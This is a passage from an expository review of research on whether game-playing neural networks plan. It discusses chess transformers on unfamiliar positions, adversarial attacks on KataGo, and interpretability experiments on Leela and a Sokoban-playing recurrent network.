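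Thirty people took part, half with two seconds for each response and half with 0.7 seconds. Full planning was stronger in the group with more time, and the plan-until-habit pattern was stronger in the hurried group, although only after rewarded trials. When Keramati and colleagues fitted mixtures of the three strategies to the first choice, the best model for both groups combined full planning with plan-until-habit and left out pure habit. The hurried group gave more weight to plan-until-habit. People who relied more on plan-until-habit at the first choice also relied more on pure habit at the second, where only one step was left to plan.

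This result depends on stored values. An agent that looked one step ahead and then stopped, with no stored values to use, would see no reward for either first choice and have no reason to prefer one. People did have preferences, so they must have had some estimate of how good the middle states were. The middle agent in the eight-payoff tree works the same way.

The experiment was small, and the warning from Akam and colleagues applies to it. The transition probabilities stayed fixed, so people could in principle have learned rules that link where they last found a reward to their next first choice. Such rules would less easily explain the shallower planning under time pressure, unless hurried people also learned simpler rules.

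Experience seems to reduce planning as well. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes an experiment by Gläscher and colleagues, who taught people where their first choices led before telling them what the results were worth. Their earliest good choices had to come from planning, because nobody had yet earned a reward, but planning's influence soon fell sharply. In Sezener and colleagues' model, planning declines gradually. As stored values become more accurate, simulating another step is less likely to change the decision, so an experienced agent builds a shallower search tree.

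People can thus plan more or less far ahead depending on their time and experience. Researchers can't vary how long a feedforward chess network computes on a position, so they have to change its input.

### Chess from a shuffled start

Since a chess network's input does not specify what counts as winning, researchers have mostly changed the positions rather than the goal. In Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, the pieces on each side's back row start in a shuffled order, and nearly all the rules stay the same. Memorised openings are of little use, but a player can still work out the consequences of moves.

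Ruoss and colleagues entered their smallest main network, with 9 million parameters, in Chess960 games on Lichess. It had a blitz rating of 2054 in standard chess but only 1539 in Chess960, playing against bots. On a single rating scale, a player rated 515 points lower would be expected to score about 5% against the stronger player. The comparison is rough because the two ratings come from different games and player pools, but a fall of this size probably reflects a real loss of strength. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that the new positions were too different from the training data.

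Opening knowledge alone may not explain the fall. The training data excluded repeated positions, so the network saw common openings only a few times each and had little chance to memorise them. It may have relied on more general patterns, such as where pieces usually stand and which plans suit them, and shuffling the back row disrupts these patterns too.

### Positions that training left out

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, controlled the training data more carefully. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's best move, using the same collection of positions as Ruoss and colleagues. But they first removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions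 can arise when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece.

They then tested the network on ordinary positions and on several unfamiliar kinds. The network chose from all 1,968 moves it can output, with no program to filter out illegal ones. They judged each move by whether it was Stockfish's first choice or among its top ten.

| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
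|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary positions from games | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Crowds of knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network had learned how the pieces move and could apply those rules in new settings. Only four of its moves in the unfamiliar puzzles were illegal, and all four involved pinned pieces, which can't move without exposing their own king to capture. It rarely made this mistake, since 342 puzzles had a pinned piece on the board. Recognising a pin means taking account of what the opponent could do next, but it doesn't require look-ahead, because a reflex that detects a king, a piece and an attacker in a line would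 work just as well.

The puzzles give the fairest comparison of move quality, because each usually has only one good move. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, chance alone could produce the difference between 70.5% and 67.7%. When the network had to find the whole solution, its success fell slightly more, from 58.8% to 54.7%. It therefore lost little of its tactical skill when a board contained an extra queen. Both a reflex based on general features and a short look-ahead could carry over to such boards. The result is mainly evidence against the idea that the network recognises whole positions.

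### Why a good move can count as a mistake

First-choice accuracy is a poor measure of quality when several moves are equally good. Suppose a position has four perfect moves, and Stockfish and the network each pick one at random. They will agree only 25% of the time, although neither makes a mistake. In a puzzle with one good move, two perfect players always agree. So the network's 22.7% accuracy in Chess960 starting positions does not mean that it chose badly in the other 77.3%.

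Counting the top ten moves creates the opposite problem. A starting position allows at most 20 legal moves, and Mészáros and colleagues note that neither player tends to push a pawn by a single square, which leaves about 12. If the network picked one of those 12 at random and Stockfish's top ten all came from the same 12, the move would be in the top ten 83% of the time, only slightly below the actual 88.8%.

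Across the 959 starting positions, the network moved the third or fourth pawn from the left two squares forward (c4 or d4 in chess notation) in 72% of cases. Stockfish chose one of these moves in 28% of cases and spread its choices over many more pawns. Both moves are popular openings in standard chess, so the network seems to have played familiar first moves without much regard to how the pieces behind the pawns were arranged. This looks more like reflex than planning, although several moves may be almost equally good so early in a game.

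Having many good moves may also explain part of the drop in positions with extra pieces. A player with three queens can often win in dozens of ways, and the top ten moves will not include them all. The same applies to the most extreme boards, where White has 3 to 15 knights and 2 to 4 rooks against a lone king. Mészáros and colleagues consider the results on these boards a failure to adapt, and 2% is very low, but a move outside Stockfish's top ten could still keep a winning position. Measuring how much each move reduced the chance of winning would better separate harmless choices from blunders.

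### Whole games under new conditions

Full games avoid this problem, because the result depends only on whether the moves are good enough. In tournaments run by Mészáros and colleagues, the network played 100 games against each of five weakened versions of Stockfish. The tournaments covered standard chess, Chess960 and Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no other pieces. White still tries to checkmate the black king, but Black wins by capturing every pawn. Ordinary Stockfish can't pursue this goal, so they used a related program, Fairy-Stockfish, for Horde. The network also played on Lichess.

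| Game | Tournament score | Place out of six | Lichess rating | Average rating of Lichess opponents | Lichess games against humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61% | 3rd | 1550 | 1572 | 14% |
| Chess960 | 36% | 5th | 1571 | 2041 | 57% |
| Horde | 15% | 6th | 1178 | 1650 | 76% |

In the tournament, the network lost much of its strength in Chess960, even though full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side. On Lichess, however, its ratings for Chess960 and standard chess were almost the same. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also depend on familiar patterns and openings, so shuffling the pieces weakens both sides. Against Stockfish, only the network suffers, because Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position. This would also explain why Ruoss and colleagues' network did so much worse against bots. The Lichess evidence is weaker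 than the tournament evidence, though, because the researchers could not choose the opponents, who were much stronger in Chess960.

Horde changes the position and Black's goal, but not White's goal. The network still won more tournament games as Black (76 of 250) than as White (31 of 250). Capturing pieces is usually good in standard chess, and Black needs to do it in Horde, so a network that kept its tendency from standard chess to capture would do better as Black without adopting a new goal. Black also has a slight advantage in Horde among Lichess players generally.

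The network's input did not identify the game as Horde, so its poor play there is not evidence against internal search. To test a changed goal soundly, researchers would need to include the goal in the network's input, train the network on several goals, and test it on combinations of goals and positions left out of training. No chess experiment described here does this.

### Search can fail on unfamiliar positions too

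A network that plays worse on unfamiliar positions may still be searching, because a search program that uses a learned evaluator can fail there too. Suppose an agent in the eight-payoff tree searches two steps ahead and uses stored values to compare the four positions it finds. After the payoff of RLR drops to 0, the stored value of going right and then left is still 9. The agent searches correctly but ends with 1, because this outdated value leads it to pick the wrong position.

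Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go engines, which combines a trained network with Monte Carlo tree search. The adversary won more than 97% of its games when KataGo used enough search to play at a superhuman level, even though the adversary plays Go badly by normal standards. In its most successful attack, it lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Human experts have learned the attack and used it without help from a computer.

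More search reduced the adversary's success, but it still won most of its games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Because the search relies on the network's evaluations, it does not detect the danger until a line of play reaches the capture, and it gives little priority to moves that would defend the ring.

Further training did not reliably solve the problem either. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network architecture. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them, mostly with new variations on the ring.

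KataGo was certainly searching in these games, since a separate program carried out the search. Its failures therefore show that a system can search a great deal and still play very badly in unfamiliar positions. The drop in performance in Chess960 could likewise come from a network that looks several plies ahead but evaluates the resulting positions poorly.

A useful control would be to run the same network with and without explicit search on both familiar and unfamiliar positions. If search restored most of the strength lost on unfamiliar positions, the network's evaluation of later positions would still be sound, and the weakness would be in what it can compute in a single forward pass. If search helped little, poor evaluation would be the more likely cause. The chess experiments can't separate these causes because they compared networks with outside opponents that differed in both search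 and evaluation. Sokoban agents that keep running on boards larger than any in training allow a related comparison, because researchers can vary an agent's computing time without changing its parameters.

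## Interventions inside a chess-playing network

Most chess research that reads or alters a network's activations studies a single Leela network, T82, without its search program. T82 is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It learned from the results of tree searches guided by an earlier Leela network, which supports the training claim. The experiments test whether T82 also looks ahead.

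T82 is convenient to study because every layer updates a separate set of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. A move's score depends only on the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also keep information about future moves on the squares where those moves take place, so they looked there.

Information passes between squares through attention heads, 24 in each layer. Each head gives every ordered pair of squares an attention weight, which sets how much information it copies from one square to the other. There are 4,096 of these weights per head and about 1.5 million in the whole network.

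### Patching, ablation and probes on one puzzle

In the earlier puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6 and then mates with the rook on h4. When Black's h-pawn captures the knight, it opens the h-file for the rook.

Activation patching tests whether the network's choice of the knight move depends on h4. The researchers run the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board where the knight move no longer works. Then they run the puzzle again, but in one layer they replace one square's activations with those from the altered board and let the later layers use them. If the probability of the knight move drops sharply, the choice depended on something in the original activations.

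The alteration has to be subtle. A new black pawn attacking g6 would change the output of both a reflex and a look-ahead mechanism. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred small changes for each position, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, and filtered them with a much weaker network of 390,000 parameters. They kept changes that spoiled the right move for Leela but barely affected the weaker network. In the example, the two boards differ on h6. Patching h6 has the largest effect in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers, and g6 in the late ones.

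Ablation switches off part of the network. Researchers might zero out the single weight that one attention head uses to copy information from square h4 to square g6, then measure how much the output changes.

A probe is a small model trained to read a fact, such as the square where the rook will land, from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but the network may not use it. Patching and ablation test whether the network uses the information. All three methods need controls, such as other squares, other weights or a network with random parameters.

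### The third move in 22,500 puzzles

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions last at least three plies. They removed puzzles that the weaker network could solve and kept those where Leela gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50%. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained.

They measured effects in log-odds, which for a probability p is

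ln(p / (1 − p)).

In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among all squares other than the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

When attention heads were patched instead of squares, one head, L12H12, stood out. It often copies information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square, where the network needs it to score the move. Zeroing the single attention weight that connects these two squares lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles and had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. The pathway therefore matters a lot in some puzzles, but not in most.

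Other heads follow the movement of a particular piece. The researchers identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads by inspecting their weights. If the third move is a knight move, the knight heads could help the network work out what the knight would attack from its new square. To test this, the researchers took puzzles whose solutions continued beyond the third move and stopped the heads for the piece moved on that turn from carrying information out of its new square. The log-odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece had little effect.

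The probe predicted the target square of the third move from Leela's activations and the target square of the first move. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random parameters. The choice of puzzles partly explains the high accuracy, because Leela solves all of them and the replies are nearly forced, so there is usually only one third move to predict.

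Jenner and colleagues do not give a full account of the network's algorithm, and they chose positions where look-ahead was likely to be useful. Most importantly, they followed only the winning line and did not test whether the network compares it with other lines, so their result supports look-ahead but not search.

The puzzles also contain an unusual number of sacrifices. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent replies by moving to the square where the first move landed, usually capturing the piece that just moved. The effects were weaker in the other 17%, where the special weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined. This head may therefore serve mainly to handle sacrifices.

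### Longer lines and a second candidate

Cruz extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves, so the seventh is the solver's fourth. The probes were less accurate for later moves. For the seventh move, they were only slightly more accurate than probes on a random network, and patching that move's square had a small effect. Seven moves is therefore close to the limit of what these methods can detect, and the network probably doesn't look that far ahead reliably.

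He also sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. A future move had the strongest influence on the first move when the two moves just before it shared a square, as in a sacrifice and its capture. The influence was weaker when all three squares differed, and weakest when the future move captured the piece the opponent had just moved. This order held for the third and fifth moves and, less clearly, for the seventh. L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth move in some puzzles. The network thus seems to reuse some components for different future moves.

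Its behaviour still varied greatly with the position. L12H12 mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in longer lines that did not. In three-move puzzles where every move landed on a different square, no single head had a large effect.

Probes could read the opponent's moves from the activations, but patching the squares of those moves had little direct effect on the network's choice. Jenner and colleagues had seen the same thing and suggested that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse.

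To look for alternative lines, Cruz selected puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and each later move in both lines at least 70%. He also excluded checkmates and required the first and third moves of the two lines to land on four different squares. Only about 600 of some four million puzzles met these conditions, and the groups he analysed contained between 36 and 111 puzzles each.

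In positions with two candidate lines, patching the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. For instance, if the candidates are a knight move and a bishop move, disrupting the bishop's follow-up makes the knight move more likely. In these positions, attention head L12H12 carried information from later moves back to earlier ones within each line, and little between the two lines.

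### How much of this is search

Leela's network represents future moves, and the experiment with piece-movement heads suggests that it evaluates some of their consequences. Cruz found that it can do this for two lines at once, at least in carefully selected positions.

A search must also compare its lines, and the evidence for that is weaker, because the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 100%. Suppose two moves each have a probability of 50%. If patching lowers the score of one by 1, the probability of the other rises to 73%, even if the two lines don't affect each other anywhere before the output. Choosing the higher of two separate scores is still a comparison, like the middle agent's choice between 5 and 9, so this could count as a very narrow search. But a program that uses the result along one line to decide how far to explore another does much more than this.

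Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found more evidence of separate scoring in BT4, a newer Leela network. They approximated each layer with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and traced which features affected each move. They compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. On average, 7% of the features in the combined sets appeared in both, falling to under 2% when the network strongly preferred one move. This is consistent with the network working on several candidate moves in parallel, but each set of features belongs to a first move and may not describe a whole line.

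A chess search also has to compare the opponent's possible replies. The patching studies mostly used puzzles with one obvious reply, so they can't show whether the network does this.

There is also little evidence that T82, whose depth is fixed, relies more on its deeper layers when a solution is longer. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied a related question in Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players and takes a skill rating as part of its input. Litman removed each attention head in turn and used the effects to calculate the average depth at which the network computed a move's score. Raising the skill rating from 700 to 2500 shifted this average about 0.9 layers deeper for knight moves that attack the king and queen together.

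If greater skill meant longer internal search, the shift should be larger for longer solutions. Litman measured how much further a puzzle's solution shifted than the best other move in the same position. The extra shift was 0.15 layers for mate in one, 0.10 for mate in two and 0.12 for mate in three, and these differences were within the margin of error. For the knight attack on king and queen, it was 0.51 layers. The kind of tactic mattered more than the length of the solution, which gives some support to the idea that such networks learn tactical patterns. This is weak evidence about Leela, though, because Maia-3 is smaller and learned from human moves instead of search results.

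### Solutions that the last layers override

Cruz noticed that L12H12 sometimes still connected the squares of the winning line in puzzles that Leela got wrong. Sandmann and colleagues studied such failures in detail in work published in 2025 and revised in 2026. They used the logit lens, which applies a network's output stage to an earlier layer's activations to show what the output would be if the computation stopped there. Because Leela's layers repeatedly rescale the activations, the researchers kept the later layers' rescaling steps and removed everything else those layers contribute.

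The resulting players grew stronger with depth, but unevenly. In a tournament, the policy read after layer 5 was rated 993, and the one after layer 10 only 1082. The second-to-last layer reached 1670 and the complete network 2268. In one puzzle with a winning knight sacrifice, the early layers favoured captures, and two middle layers favoured a queen check that loses the queen. A late layer favoured a quiet rook move, and the complete network gave the sacrifice a probability of 88%. The low ratings of the middle layers may partly reflect the method, since those layers may hold information in a form that the output stage can't decode.

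In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in some earlier layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using nearly the same filters as the earlier study, they found 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They also checked that the network gave each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the preceding moves had been played, so it could follow the winning line after the first move.

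About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and most of the right moves are checks or captures. In 68% of cases, the network replaces the right move with a quiet one. Nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate.

| | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 23,601 | 8,648 |
| Best probe accuracy for the third move | 90% | 79% |
| Network's estimated chance of winning, before the right move | 63.0% | 21.6% |
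| Network's estimated chance of winning, after the right move | 88.6% | 75.6% |

An earlier layer might favor the right move without looking ahead, since a simple bias toward checks and captures would often pick it. So Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's target square had a larger effect than 95% of the same patches on random squares. By this measure, it was present in 86% of the puzzles they could test.

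The next experiment tested whether the right move depended on look-ahead. It used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the network still ranked the right move first in the second-to-last layer. Removing the one weight in head L12H12 that connects the third move to the first caused the right move to lose its top rank in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when all the head's other weights were removed. Another head, L13H3, carries some of the same information, and removing the matching weight in both heads raised the share to 44.4%. Because the information can also take other routes, these results give only lower bounds on how often the right move depended on look-ahead. They show that look-ahead helped produce many of the solutions that the network later dropped, though a simpler preference may have been enough in the remaining puzzles.

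The change comes very late. In 63% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, must displace it. The researchers also measured how each layer's preferred moves would change the scores for concepts in Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as king safety and threats. Earlier layers favoured moves that create threats, while later layers put more weight on safety.

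They then tried to reverse this shift by steering the network. They used positions from ordinary games to calculate a direction in the activations that changes how much weight the output gives to a concept. Pushing the second-to-last layer's activations to reduce the weight given to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same setting solved 519 more puzzles and failed 129 that it had solved before. Random directions helped much less.

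The result is good evidence that a preference for caution contributes to the failures. However, with steering, the network also solved 34% of the general puzzles that it had not solved at any layer. Steering therefore does more than restore overridden solutions. It also makes the network play more boldly, and bold moves tend to work in puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether training would have favoured the network's final output on the forgotten puzzles. They ran Leela's self-play search on these puzzles with the original training settings, since the share of visits the search gave each move would have been the training target. The right move received 93.1% of visits on average, and the network's second-to-last layer was closer to the target than its final output in 77.5% of the puzzles. Such positions probably never came up in training, so the network likely learned a cautious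 habit that works well in ordinary games and applied it to positions where it fails.

The network's own value estimates provide a further test of internal search. Sandmann and colleagues had the network evaluate the positions after the correct move and after the move it chose. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, it gave the position after the correct move a higher chance of winning. A one-ply search over just these two moves, with the network judging the results, would therefore nearly always pick the correct one. A single forward pass fails to do so, which means that any look-ahead inside it does not reliably match even this small external search.

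Lin and colleagues describe a similar failure in BT4 in a position with a mate in one. White can checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of 28.8% and prefers a pawn capture at 35.8%. Removing White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, raises the probability of the checkmating move to 91.7%. Switching off the feature that detects this pawn has almost the same effect. The researchers conclude that the network gives too much weight to defence in this position. Such failures are rare, since BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, but a search of every legal move would solve all of them.

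### Chosen puzzles, tactical patterns and competing influences

The choice of puzzles limits how far the results apply. The original 22,500 were hard for a weak network, easy for Leela and nearly forced, and most involved a sacrifice. This selection can't easily explain why patching the third move's square has so much more effect than patching others, but it prevents anyone from using the results to estimate how often the network looks ahead in a normal game. The forgotten puzzles extend the evidence a little, to positions where Leela gives the wrong answer but the effects are similar. These are still hard tactical positions, and quiet positions remain largely unexamined.

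Learned tactical patterns are a more serious alternative explanation. In the knight sacrifice, the network could have learned to recognise a knight that can give check on g6, a pawn that can capture it, and a rook that can reach the h-file. A reflex triggered by this combination might mark h4 as important and send a signal to g6. Researchers would then find that h4 matters and that an attention head connects it to g6. A probe could even predict the rook's future square.

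Lin and colleagues traced a line with this same sacrifice and mate in BT4, and their findings fit either explanation. One feature represents the enemy pawn's control of g6, a group of features represents a rook attack at h4, and another feature passes this information to g6. In a different position, they found a feature that marks squares where an enemy rook or queen could give check within two moves, even with up to two pieces in the way. A network can calculate such a feature from the current board without following any particular line. The feature resembles look-ahead but does not account for whether the pieces in the way would move.

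Cruz acknowledges that his experiments can't separate real planning from sophisticated pattern matching. He found that the network uses similar machinery for the third and fifth moves, which is evidence against it having memorised a separate pattern for every tactic. But it uses different heads for checkmates and other lines, which suggests a collection of specialised methods.

The two explanations also overlap. If the activations on h4 represent the rook's arrival after the pawn has captured, and the network uses that information to choose the knight move, then it is looking ahead, even if it learned to do so by recognising a common pattern. If they represent only that a rook can reach h4 now, the response is a reflex. The experiment with piece-movement heads supports look-ahead because it suggests that the network computes the moves a piece would have from a square it has not yet reached.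 But a fixed rule about which squares a piece can reach in two moves could produce some of the same effect.

The results fit better with look-ahead as one of several influences on the network's choice of move than with a full internal search. Look-ahead can decide the move in some tactical positions, but a preference for safe moves can outweigh it, and it may play no part in other positions. The exact boundary between look-ahead and pattern recognition is still unclear.

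The patching experiments disrupt a future move and show that the network's choice depends on information stored at that move's square. A stronger test would insert a different future move into the activations and check whether the network then plays the first move of the line leading to it. This would show whether the network uses that information as a plan.

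## Interventions inside a Sokoban-playing network

Researchers have written a different plan into the activations of a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and the network then carried it out. In Sokoban, the player moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a box in a corner stays there and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and an 8×8 playable area.

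Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). It has three recurrent layers and runs them three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of sequential computation. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board and carries them over to the next move, so the network's memory is laid out like the board. The network updates the numbers for each square mainly from the squares next to it.

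The DRC learned to play through model-free reinforcement learning, without a search program or a supplied model of the rules. It received 10 points for solving a level, 1 for each box pushed onto a target, and a small penalty for every step. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of unseen levels. A large feedforward network solved 96%, and an agent designed to simulate future steps with a learned model solved 84%.

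Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data and improve with more thinking time, and the DRC did all three. When they raised the number of boxes from four to seven, its success fell by only 3.5%, against 18.5% for a version with one layer that ran once per move. But good general reflexes might also work with extra boxes, so the thinking-time result is more informative.

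### What the network gains from extra time

Guez and colleagues gave the network more time by making the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept processing the unchanged board. The network then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A recurrent network without the board-shaped memory did not improve.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and found a similar gain. Showing it the first observation for six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, and the gain shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. The extra steps mostly prevented early mistakes. Without them, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early in the levels that it solved only with the extra steps. In one level, it normally begins by moving a nearby box one square,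 and its next pushes block another box's route. With the extra steps, it starts with a different box and leaves the route open.

The trained agent also walks in a small circle at the start of some levels without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of them starting within the first five steps, and ran several tests of whether the cycles serve to give the agent more time to compute.

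- Six forced thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles.
- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- When they retrained the network with an option to stand still at a lower penalty, standing still replaced many of the cycles, and the total time spent on both stayed about the same.

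They also used probes to read the network's intended box pushes. At the start of a cycle, these readings matched the agent's later behaviour less well than at comparable moments in other levels. The match improved about 60% faster during cycles than outside them. Some cycles are probably accidental, but most seem to give the network time to work out its next pushes.

If the network had only a fixed store of reflexes, we would not expect any of this, since it should respond to the same board in the same way every time. Pacing would only reduce its reward, so training should have removed it.

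The network could benefit from extra thinking time without searching. It may need the time to move information across the board. It starts each level with no memory of it, and most information moves only one square per layer, so even a simple judgement about distant parts of the board takes several passes. Another explanation is that the network improves a single plan with rules of thumb and never compares it with an alternative. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues leaned towards this second explanation, with low confidence. They could not find a place where the network stored a value for each plan, and the thinking time a level needed did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search program, examined to solve it.

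They also found that a feedforward network with no memory between moves holds a similar plan. A probe could read the network's future box pushes about as well as the DRC's, even though the network recomputed its plan in a single pass for every move. It solved 59% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 77% for the DRC. A network can therefore represent a long plan without taking extra time to compute it. To find out how the DRC produces its plan, researchers had to look at its activations.

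### Reading the plan and replacing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for saying that an agent plans. It must form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does. They tested a DRC of the same design but gave it the board as symbols instead of coloured pixels.

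For the first condition, they trained probes on the 32 numbers that a layer keeps for a single square. One probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which side. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Probes that were also given the neighbouring squares were hardly more accurate, so the network stores each part of its plan at the square it involves.

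The plan is a map of pushes and steps, with little information about when each will happen. Bush and colleagues also looked for timing information by training probes to predict each of the agent's next ten actions. These probes only slightly outperformed probes given the board alone.

Changes in the map provide the evidence for the second condition. In one level, the network's first plan takes a box through a short corridor, where it would cut the agent off from another box and target. Within a few passes, the plan switches to a longer route that keeps the corridor open. In other levels, the network first assigns two boxes to one target, then reassigns one of them. It also reroutes a box when the researchers add a wall partway through a level. These examples suggest evaluation, but most come from levels the researchers designed to make plans easy to see, and they don't show how the network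 detects a bad route.

For the third condition, Bush and colleagues built 400 levels with a short route and a long route, and tried to make the agent take the long one by adding the probe's vectors to its activations. They added the vector for "never" on the squares of the short route, and the vector for the direction that leads along the long route on that route's first square. They counted a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. The routes were paths for the agent in half of the levels and paths for a box in the other half.

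| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's path, trained probe | Box's path, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the examples the researchers show, the probes afterwards detected a connected plan along the long route. The network had filled in squares that nobody had edited. This is stronger evidence than the patching experiments gave in chess, although the researchers had to keep blocking the short route at every step.

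The edits are less reliable in harder levels. In 2024 experiments, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change one planned box push at a time in difficult standard levels and succeeded in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 83% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked, partly because edits tend to fail when the new push would obviously trap a box. Edits to the agent's own planned steps worked in only 7% of cases. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually went back to a better plan, so it was still checking its plan as it moved.

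Bush and colleagues also observed how the network forms plans. Chains of planned pushes extend forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they meet. This resembles bidirectional search, in which a program works from the start and the goal at the same time. However, the network can extend all its chains at once, whereas standard search programs expand one position at a time.

An attempted replication by AI agents partly supports these findings. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents the trained network and the research question, but not the original paper or internet access. On average, the agents recovered 8.3 of the paper's 11 main findings. They did best on the probing results and less well on plan formation and interventions, and they did not find the two-way search. This was not a fully independent check,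 because the original paper may have been in the language models' training data and Chung worked on both studies. The network's weights provide better evidence for two-way search.

### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025, revised 2026), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced much of the process through those weights. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers, called channels, for every square. They inspected all 96 channels and labelled 59 as path channels. A typical path channel stands for one direction. For example, strong activity in the "box right" channel at a square represents a plan to push a box right from that square.

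Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover steps 10 to 50. This lets the network plan for two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions. The network stores the later push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term channel after the first box has passed.

The network's first layers start a plan by detecting boxes, targets and the agent in the picture of the board and switching on path channels next to them. This creates the beginning of a route at a box and the end of one at a target.

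It then extends these fragments with small grids of weights, which the researchers call plan extension kernels. If the "box right" channel is active at one square, a forward kernel activates the same channel one square further right, where the box would be after the push. A backward kernel extends a route from the target towards the squares a box could have come from. Other kernels add turns, but their weights are smaller, so the network tends to continue straight until something stops it. Together the kernels encode how a push changes a box's position, which is part of a model of the game's rules that the network learned without being given one.

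Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels. These values stop a route from growing into a wall, and the extension kernels also carry them back along the route, weakening it square by square. In one large test level, a route growing backwards from the target goes straight on at a junction, turns a corner and hits a wall. Negative values then travel back towards the junction and weaken the route until the other branch takes over and connects with the route growing from the box.

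To test this account, the researchers changed the negative values at the wall to positive ones. The bad route then stayed active, and the network's plan went through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, at moments when a planned push had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones. Short-term channels also receive negative values for other reasons, which may explain the lower figure.

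One of those reasons is that, at each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, so the most active direction soon shuts off the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism and tested it on a level with two equally good routes from a box to a target, one down then right, the other right then down. Both routes were active at first, but within two steps one had shut off the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both stayed active.

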